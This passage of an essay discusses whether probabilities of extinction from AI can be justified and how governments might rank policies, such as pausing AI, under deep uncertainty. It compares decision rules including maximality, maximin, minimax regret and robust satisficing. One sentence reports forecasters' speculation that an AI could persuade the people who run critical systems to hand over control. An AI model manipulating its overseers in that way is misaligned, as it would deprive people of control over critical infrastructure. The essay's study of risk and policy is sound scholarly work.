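Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. Their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they compare you with, but they can tolerate that. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Popper had made a similar point about history as a whole. In a passage quoted on the blog Farnam Street, he says that even the most careful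 study of a single caterpillar won't let you predict that it will turn into a butterfly if you haven't seen other caterpillars.

Even plentiful data can fail to justify a probability. Titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of attacks falls in a regular way as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. Titotal warns against taking this estimate seriously, because the death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand and the trend has to be extended ten million times further. The true chance could be a thousand times lower if the trend curved down very slightly, or much higher if a new weapon were developed.

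A good enough theory can justify a probability without past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two in three chance of catching a suspect. He has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, but not which bust contains it. Some researchers have tried to estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people would keep control.

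That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Titotal cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates for the next five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament's written explanations and found speculation much like anyone else's, such as an AI persuading the people who run critical systems to hand over control.

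### Can a track record expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if some forecasters are better than others at judging tiny probabilities, we can't find out who they are and give their estimates more weight. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one exaggerates tiny probabilities by never giving an answer below 1%. If the probabilities of the events they forecast were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster had the better score under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

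Those numbers depend on mixing rare events with common ones and comparing overall scores. We could test the exaggerator much faster by asking only about rare events and counting how many happen. Suppose he gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If he were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, so when none does, we have good reason to doubt him.

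Someone who is good at judging the chances of rare earthquakes or bank failures may still have no special knowledge of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. A common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. This is only partly a criticism. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in 100,000, she has reason under this rule to answer about 5%, the average, which is also the figure she should act on. Her answer is biased only if she puts too much weight on the 10%.

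Titotal describes how estimates can end up too high. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and settle on a 5% chance that it will. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, some 700 times lower. People can know very little about a subject and still have good reason to think that something almost certainly won't happen. Other errors push estimates down, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave these out, because they hold that only people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers.

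### If governments stopped using numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster from AI at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies an optimist's figure of around 0.015%. We can see that she and they meant different things by "optimist" only because she gave a number.

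Words such as "unlikely" hide disagreements of this sort. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer reported that 23 NATO officers gave widely different percentages when he asked what such phrases meant. People can also use numbers to check whether their own beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted attack that blacks out the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times her overall estimate. If she had said only that she wasn't very worried but that a blackout would worry her more, nobody could have caught the mistake.

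Defenders of forecasting add that changes in the estimates for unusual events can be informative. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, while some commentators were still saying that it wouldn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only physical systems have useful odds. But there had been many earlier invasions, satellites could photograph the troops, and the outcome was known within three months. Forecasts of long-range survival have none of these advantages, so the example supports using probabilities to report changes of mind more than it supports trusting the size of any one estimate.

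### Levels and differences

To choose between policies, we need to know which gives the better chance of survival, and we can sometimes know this without knowing either probability. Suppose a policy would raise the chance of surviving one well-understood danger from 90% to 95%, and let U be the chance of surviving everything else, including things not yet invented. If the policy doesn't change U, then U doesn't affect which option is safer.

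The Popper-Deutsch argument applies to the last condition, and so to differences between survival probabilities as well as to the probabilities themselves. A pause in AI development might delay a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic, or one that would have caused it. If the policy lowers U by more than about 5% of its value, it does more harm than good, and nobody can check whether it does by listing discoveries that haven't been made.

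The problem is more serious for some policies than for others. Keeping missile submarines further from a rival's coast probably has little effect on future science, but a policy that slows all research affects survival almost entirely through what people do or don't discover. The argument is therefore strongest against the comparison Deutsch cares most about, between faster and slower growth of knowledge.

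The unforeseen discoveries that a pause delays don't change its expected effect if they are as likely to be harmful as helpful, and matter as much either way. That assumption is plausible for trivial choices, such as which day to post a letter. It is less plausible when we already have serious arguments on both sides, as we do for slowing research. Greaves calls this condition complex cluelessness, an idea that Masrani also criticises.

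Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker against estimates of the difference a policy makes. We have no past cases of extinction by AI, but we do have many cases of what happens when people test machines before using them, report accidents or limit access to dangerous materials. These cases can support a judgement that a measure helps, even if we can't work out from them how much. Titotal reasons in a similar way about Sagan's worry that asteroid deflection could be misused. Very few people want to kill everyone, the job would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of people, and it is easier to miss the Earth than to hit it. This argument is persuasive across a wide range of estimates, but it still depends on rough numbers, because natural impacts are also very rare and even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit.

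A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a further difficulty, which is how to judge what an AI safety policy adds. Companies want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work is part of making a product. With climate change we can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to reduce emissions, but it is much harder to describe AI development without safety work.

Another reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident about their own comparison. They say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and left the argument to a later essay. The claim only compares the risk with and without restrictions, so they don't need to know how large the risk is. But "likely" is still a judgement of probability about the same future, and there is no reference class for the outcome, so the claim has to meet the standard of justification that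 they set for everybody else.

### Does "go faster" need a probability?

Deutsch would say that his advice doesn't depend on odds. He told Walker that it is rational to act on the best explanation, meaning the one whose rivals have failed under criticism. For example, he doesn't need to calculate his chance of survival to decide against stepping into fast motorway traffic. It might all be a hologram, but he rejects the theory that he would be unharmed because it is a bad one.

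Deutsch argues for speed on the grounds that evils come from a lack of knowledge. In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he says that only the laws of physics can make it impossible to create that knowledge. If he is right, every threat to civilisation that physics allows us to stop has a solution. But we may not find the solution in time, so the claim that our problems are soluble is compatible with a 99% chance of survival and with a 1% chance. The debate summary in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015) describes Rees as optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. A person can accept everything Deutsch says about knowledge and still share that pessimism.

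To conclude from "knowledge can save us" that we should "go faster", Deutsch must also assume that speeding up will bring protection in time more often than it brings disaster. He seems to believe this, since he told Walker that "the good guys have a natural advantage". That is a judgement about which outcome is more likely, though it needs no figure. He also judges likelihood in particular cases. He told Pinker that without the war it was very unlikely that anyone would have built nuclear weapons by 1945, but that the secret would have come out by now.

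One of Deutsch's stories shows how hard this is to avoid. A prisoner condemned to death wins a delay by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In the excerpt printed by New York Moves, Deutsch lists things that might save him, such as escaping or persuading the king to change the law, and says that even if each is unlikely, "it takes only one of them". He is right that small chances add up. If there are 20 independent ways out, each with a 5% chance of working, the prisoner has a 64% chance that at least one will work. But the same arithmetic applies to dangers. If people might invent 20 terrible weapons, each with an independent 5% chance of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one will do so is also 64%. So if the prisoner should allow for new ideas that could save him, our plans should also allow for new ideas that could destroy us.

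An explanation can be enough by itself when it leaves only one reasonable choice, as on the motorway. It isn't enough when two good explanations support opposite policies. Knowledge protects people from dangers they haven't foreseen, but haste leaves them less time to check what they are doing. Criticism has refuted neither explanation, so we can't decide how fast to develop technology just by acting on the best surviving one. Deutsch accepts that there might be an argument for a moratorium on some research that makes viruses more dangerous, though he warns that "bad actors" won't observe it. To decide whether that problem outweighs the moratorium's benefit, somebody has to judge, at least roughly, how likely each result is.

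### Numbers and coercion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that it owes an explanation to those who bear the burden. This argument would matter even if the estimates were better. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, which would deprive companies and researchers of something valuable. If an official could tell them only that forecasters had put the risk at 3%, the official would not have given them a reason they could examine.

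This principle applies only to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimates may help companies and other private decision-makers. An AI company could therefore delay a launch because its staff put the risk at 5%, without persuading every reasonable critic. They also think governments can use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them and the policies at stake are milder.

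It is less clear that the principle favours leaving a dangerous technology unrestricted. The belief that a new AI system is safe enough to launch can be just as controversial as the belief that it isn't. People who doubt that the system is safe can't opt out of the danger, and Häggström's demand for consent starts from this problem. Even people who agree on every probability could disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, because the state would be using force. Someone who thinks that exposing a person to a risk of death also needs justification would put some of it on the developer.

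Governments also restrict people without precise odds. They can require a laboratory to contain a new virus before anybody knows how deadly it is, and defend the rule by explaining how such viruses spread and what has leaked from laboratories before. Here, a reason that people can examine seems to matter more than a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and their reader replied that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. If restrictions were allowed only when somebody could justify a probability, people would get the least protection from the newest technologies, because those have the shortest records.

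## How can policies be ranked when no probability can be defended?

Governments have to choose a policy even if nobody can justify a probability of survival, because carrying on as before is also a policy. Several methods can help them choose, but they sometimes give different answers.

### When the difference is firmer than the levels

Suppose civilisation has somewhere between a 50% and a 95% chance of surviving everything except one contested technology, and nobody can narrow that range. Under policy A, civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving that technology, and under policy B it has an 80% chance. The overall chance of survival is then between 45% and 86% for A, and between 40% and 76% for B.

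The two ranges overlap, but A is better throughout because the same unknown number multiplies both policies' chances. A leads by 5 percentage points if that number is 50% and by 9.5 points if it is 95%.

The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that to find out which of two acts has better expected consequences, we must first estimate the value of each. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that this is unnecessary, and the example shows why.

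The comparison fails if policy A also changes the other dangers, although A is still better if it preserves at least 0.80/0.90, or 89%, of the chance of surviving them. But if that chance could be anything from 50% to 95% under each policy separately, we can't rank the policies, because the overall chance of survival might be 45% under A and 76% under B, or 86% under A and 40% under B. Most real cases fall between these extremes, because people can often say roughly how much a policy could affect other dangers even when they can't say how large those dangers are.

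### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large an unknown would have to be to make two options equally good, then judges only whether the true value is above or below that point. Someone may have no idea how much policy A would weaken protection against pandemics and wars, but still be confident that it wouldn't reduce civilisation's chance of surviving them by as much as a ninth. If the break-even point is in the middle of the plausible range, the method can't rank the policies, but it identifies a fact worth researching.

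A small table of invented survival probabilities shows how this and several other methods work. In the first scenario, a new technology is hard to control and other dangers are mild. In the second, the technology is easy to control and would protect people from serious dangers, so the risk comes from delaying it. In the third, the world is so fragile that civilisation will probably perish whatever people do.

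| | Dangerous technology | Dangerous delay | Fragile world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Pause | 95% | 55% | 20% |
| Reordering | 60% | 70% | 25% |

Suppose the fragile world has a 20% chance of being the real one, and let h be the chance that the real one is the world of dangerous technology. The overall chances of survival are

full speed: 70% − 40% × h

pause: 48% + 40% × h

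reordering: 61% − 10% × h

Full speed and a pause are equally good when h is 27.5%. A pause is best above that value and full speed is best below it. Reordering is never best, although it comes within a point of the other two when h is near 27.5%.

If nobody can defend a value for h, there are several rules for choosing without one, and they disagree about this table.

| Rule | How it chooses | Its choice |
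|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Excludes a policy only if one rival beats it on every admissible probability | Any of the three |
| Liberal rule | Allows any policy that is best on at least one admissible probability | Full speed or a pause |
| Maximin | Picks the policy with the best worst case | Full speed |
| Minimax regret | Picks the policy that can fall least far short of the best one | A pause |
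| Robust satisficing | Picks the policy that is good enough (here, at least 60%) in the most scenarios | Reordering |

### Imprecise probabilities

A person whose evidence doesn't support a single probability can instead use the range of probabilities that her evidence doesn't exclude, called the admissible probabilities. If she thinks h could be anything from 20% to 60%, the chance of survival is between 46% and 62% at full speed, between 56% and 72% with a pause, and between 55% and 59% with reordering.

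Under the maximality rule, she may choose any policy unless a single rival beats it across the whole range. A pause beats full speed only when h is above 27.5% and beats reordering only when h is above 26%. Reordering beats full speed only when h is above 30%. She may therefore choose any of the three. If further research narrowed the range to 30–60%, a pause would beat both rivals throughout, and the rule would exclude them.

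*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) defends maximality as a plausible rule. It is attractive because it imposes no preference where the evidence supports none. But it allows reordering, which isn't the best policy on any admissible probability. The liberal rule avoids this by allowing only policies that are best on at least one admissible probability. However, it forbids the common pattern of choosing known odds over unknown ones in Ellsberg's urn problem, which maximality allows.

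Maximality can also let someone turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and another pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. The first is worth taking only if the claim has less than a 60% chance of being true, and the second only if it has more than a 40% chance. Someone whose range of probabilities for the claim runs from below 40% to above 60% may refuse each bet when it is offered. A government could likewise reject two protective programmes one after the other, even though the two together were certain to help.

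Mogensen knows of no rule that is better overall, and claims only that we can't dismiss this one. It is hard for a government to use in practice, because it permits any of three policies without ranking them.

### Worst cases and regret

Maximin ranks policies only by their worst scenario, so it always gives some guidance. For all three policies, the worst scenario is the fragile world, where full speed does best. Maximin therefore recommends full speed for a gain of ten points over a pause in that world, even though full speed loses 55 points if the technology is dangerous.

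A more moderate version ranks each policy by its lowest overall chance of survival across the admissible probabilities. When h is between 20% and 60%, these lowest values are 46% for full speed, 56% for a pause and 55% for reordering, so a pause ranks first. Mogensen objects that even this version requires people to act as though the most pessimistic estimate for each policy were correct. He says rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

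Regret is the gap between how well a policy does and how well the best available policy would have done in the same scenario.

| Regret, in percentage points | Dangerous technology | Dangerous delay | Fragile world | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Pause | 0 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Reordering | 35 | 10 | 5 | 35 |

A policy's regret in a given world is how far it falls short of the best policy for that world. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is a pause. The fragile world has less influence on this choice because no policy can do much to improve survival there.

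But adding a policy that nobody would adopt can change the choice. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that gives a 10% chance of survival if the technology is dangerous, 95% if delay is dangerous, and 30% in the fragile world. Its largest regret is 85 points. But it raises the best available chance if delay is dangerous from 80% to 95%, which increases the largest regret of a pause to 40 points. Reordering's largest regret stays at 35, so reordering now ranks first under the rule.

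Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, consider this a strong reason to use a fixed standard instead. They also argue that regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we discovered that nobody could have prevented it and its regret was therefore zero.

### Good enough in many futures

In *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a related method called robust decision making, which uses computer models to test policies against thousands of possible futures.

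Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They modelled people and firms deciding how to use energy, and set a plausible range for each uncertain input. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the much larger number of possible ones. They identified the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those inputs varied.

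They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technologies became more efficient at scale or people learned about them by using them. They also mapped which probabilities of severe climate damage and of departures from textbook economics would favour each policy, in effect a break-even analysis. The combined policy was better when both were at least moderately likely.

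The method's final step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails and use them to design a better one. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of analysis might suggest arrangements of walls that nobody had considered. Lempert and colleagues say the method reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs but doesn't determine the best strategy.

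In our table, reordering meets the 60% standard in two scenarios, while full speed and a pause each meet it in only one. At 30%, full speed ranks first because it meets the standard in all three scenarios. At 75%, full speed and a pause tie, and reordering never meets the standard. The table gives no basis for choosing which standard to use.

Counting scenarios can also bring in probabilities unnoticed, because it gives every scenario equal weight. With the standard at 75%, an analyst could break the tie in favour of full speed just by splitting "dangerous delay" into "delay ending in war" and "delay ending in a pandemic". Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to avoid when analysts count scenarios, only one of which can be real.

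One reason to ask which policies are good enough, instead of which is best, is that similar policies can split the count of probabilities on which they are best. Suppose a pause is best on 60% of the admissible probabilities and full speed is best on the other 40%. If we divide the pause into two nearly identical versions, each might be best on only 30%, and full speed would rank first. Elections have the same problem when two similar candidates split the vote. Counting every probability on which a policy is good enough avoids this problem, because both versions of the pause can be good enough on the same probabilities.

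### Keeping options open

A wrong decision is less dangerous if people can reverse it. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Launching it now gives a 60% chance of survival if it is hard to control and 95% if it is easy, while never launching gives 70% either way. Launching now gives 77.5% on average, which is better than never launching.

But if a few years of research would reveal whether the technology is easy to control, people could launch it only if it is. Even if the delay reduces the chance of survival in that case by 2%, waiting gives about an 82% chance of survival. Waiting helps because people can act on what they learn.

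The argument favours delay because people can usually build a technology later but can't un-invent it. But a pause may become permanent, as Bostrom fears, or a rival may use the time to take control. If waiting closes off the launch for good, the chance of survival is 70%. Waiting is then better than launching now only if the choice has at least a 65% chance of staying open.

The institutions that enforce a delay may also be hard to remove. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin the country's surveillance network. A pause that expires unless lawmakers renew it leaves more options open than one that continues until they vote to end it.

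In 1972, the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed measuring flexibility as the share of acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after the first decision. If there are ten such plans, and launching a technology leaves three possible while waiting leaves eight, launching scores 0.3 and waiting scores 0.8. This measure treats every plan as equally important, and somebody has to decide which plans are acceptable. Cremer and Kemp note that a person who wants humans to overcome their biological limits will see slower technological progress as a risk, while others will see faster progress as one.

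### Cluelessness

All these methods assume that analysts can list a policy's important effects. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what our actions will eventually cause. Mogensen illustrates the problem with a priest's story that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

Even trivial acts have large effects. Greaves imagines pausing to help an old lady across a road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and that can change which sperm fertilises an egg. If it does, a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of having stopped to help.

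We can't assume such effects fade or cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. The total of 10,000 equal-sized effects would typically be roughly 100 times as large as a single effect.

Greaves replies that these effects needn't stop us from choosing. We have no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a tyrant's birth than that walking past her will. We should therefore give the two possibilities equal credence, so they cancel exactly in the act's *expected* value, even though their actual effects won't cancel.

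Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which says that we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, we could divide its possible colours into "red" and "not red", which makes red 50% likely, or into ten colours, which makes red 10% likely. Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome in cases like the old lady's than Lenman supposes.

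Hilary Greaves accepts that complex cluelessness, where serious arguments point in opposite directions, is a real problem. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. One gives treats to seriously ill children, costing about $7,500 each on average. The other distributes mosquito nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a young child for about $4,500. Saving lives might make the population larger or smaller, and a larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. So many future lives could depend on that risk that even a minute change might matter more than the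 lives saved directly. If some admissible probability favours the treats, maximality doesn't require an impartial donor to prefer the nets.

He suspects that the same is true of projects meant to prevent extinction, since there is little evidence that they work. He doesn't conclude that these projects are useless, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision rule that supports those rankings without understating how uncertain we are.

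The size of the direct effect matters here. The nets have a negligible direct effect on extinction, so a tiny side effect can outweigh it. Policy A, which gives a 90% chance of surviving the contested technology, is better than policy B unless A's side effects reduce the chance of surviving everything else by a ninth. That is much harder to show than the existence of some side effects. Like Popper and Deutsch's argument, the objection is much stronger against a halt to all research.

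The liberal rule offers another reply, which Mogensen himself discusses. Someone who thinks mosquito nets are harmful because they increase the population should support family planning, not treats for ill children. Similarly, someone who fears that a pause on AI would leave people exposed to pandemics has a reason to favour better vaccines alongside the pause. This reply works only if each feared side effect has an effective remedy, and that remedy may have side effects of its own.

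### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A table of scenarios can also leave out the one that happens. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when people discover a new possibility, they should keep the relative odds of the old ones. If someone gives two scenarios 60% and 40%, and then thinks of a third that deserves 10%, the originals become 54% and 36%. The rule applies only after the discovery, so it can't be used to decide how much probability to reserve for scenarios nobody has thought of.

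Break-even analysis can help rank policies when no probability can be defended. If h is 40%, a pause gives a 64% chance of survival in our table and full speed gives 54%. If we add an "unknown" scenario with a 10% chance, full speed would have to beat a pause by 90 points in that scenario to erase the pause's lead. If the unknown scenario has a 30% chance, about 23 points would be enough. A ranking can therefore hold despite a fair amount of ignorance if the lead is large, but not if it is only a point or two.

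Mogensen and Thorstad also mention the possibility that a policy that does well enough in many known scenarios is more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, though they aren't sure whether to endorse this idea. It is plausible for food stores, which would help after almost any disaster that disrupted farming. It is less plausible for a new technology, because testing it against familiar dangers may reveal nothing about the new ones it creates.

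### Who may impose the risk?

Analysts who agreed on every number in our table could still recommend different policies if they used different rules or standards. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* asks what risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and objects to leaving that decision to whichever scientists the managers of an experiment choose to consult. Those scientists' personal standards may be sincere, but they may not match those of the public or of risk experts.

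Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about research on existential risk as a whole. They say it is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that humans will give way to enhanced successors, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that the far future should largely determine what we do now. Bostrom's definition counts a permanent freeze of technology as an existential catastrophe, even if the society then lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years. They argue that few people would call this a catastrophe.

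They also criticise using expected value when the probabilities are mostly guesses. Bostrom calculated that even a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives would make a tiny reduction in existential risk worth more than saving a billion people. On this reasoning, a large enough imagined future can justify almost any sacrifice. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, to state their moral assumptions, and to put their proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

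Cremer and Kemp respond to the objection that researchers only give advice by arguing that this advice already has influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, and a think tank passes researchers' recommendations to the British government. Cremer and Kemp largely accept a second objection, that almost everyone opposes extinction whatever they think about the far future, but say that people soon disagree when they discuss which freedoms or technologies to give up to prevent it.

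A harder objection is that a vote can make a risk more legitimate without making it smaller. Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy also improves judgement, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the best individual problem-solvers. But group members in that model can recognise a better solution when one is found. Nobody can check a forecast of survival that way, and mixing experts with superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not lead them to agree.

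Cremer and Kemp expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and report that many people already think the public is too cautious about nuclear power. Caution about one danger can increase another, as Sunstein's example of coal shows. Cremer and Kemp also suggest that outright bans may be simpler than reordering technologies, citing a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on using the weather as a weapon. That is a success, but weather control offered far less potential profit than AI does. Their preference for bans is also a judgement about an uncertain future.

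An assembly of citizens could decide what chance of survival is good enough and which freedoms people should keep, and analysts could report which policies meet those standards under which assumptions. Häggström's demand for consent would still be hard to satisfy, because an assembly in one country would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else, and nobody can ask the people who would be alive in 2200.
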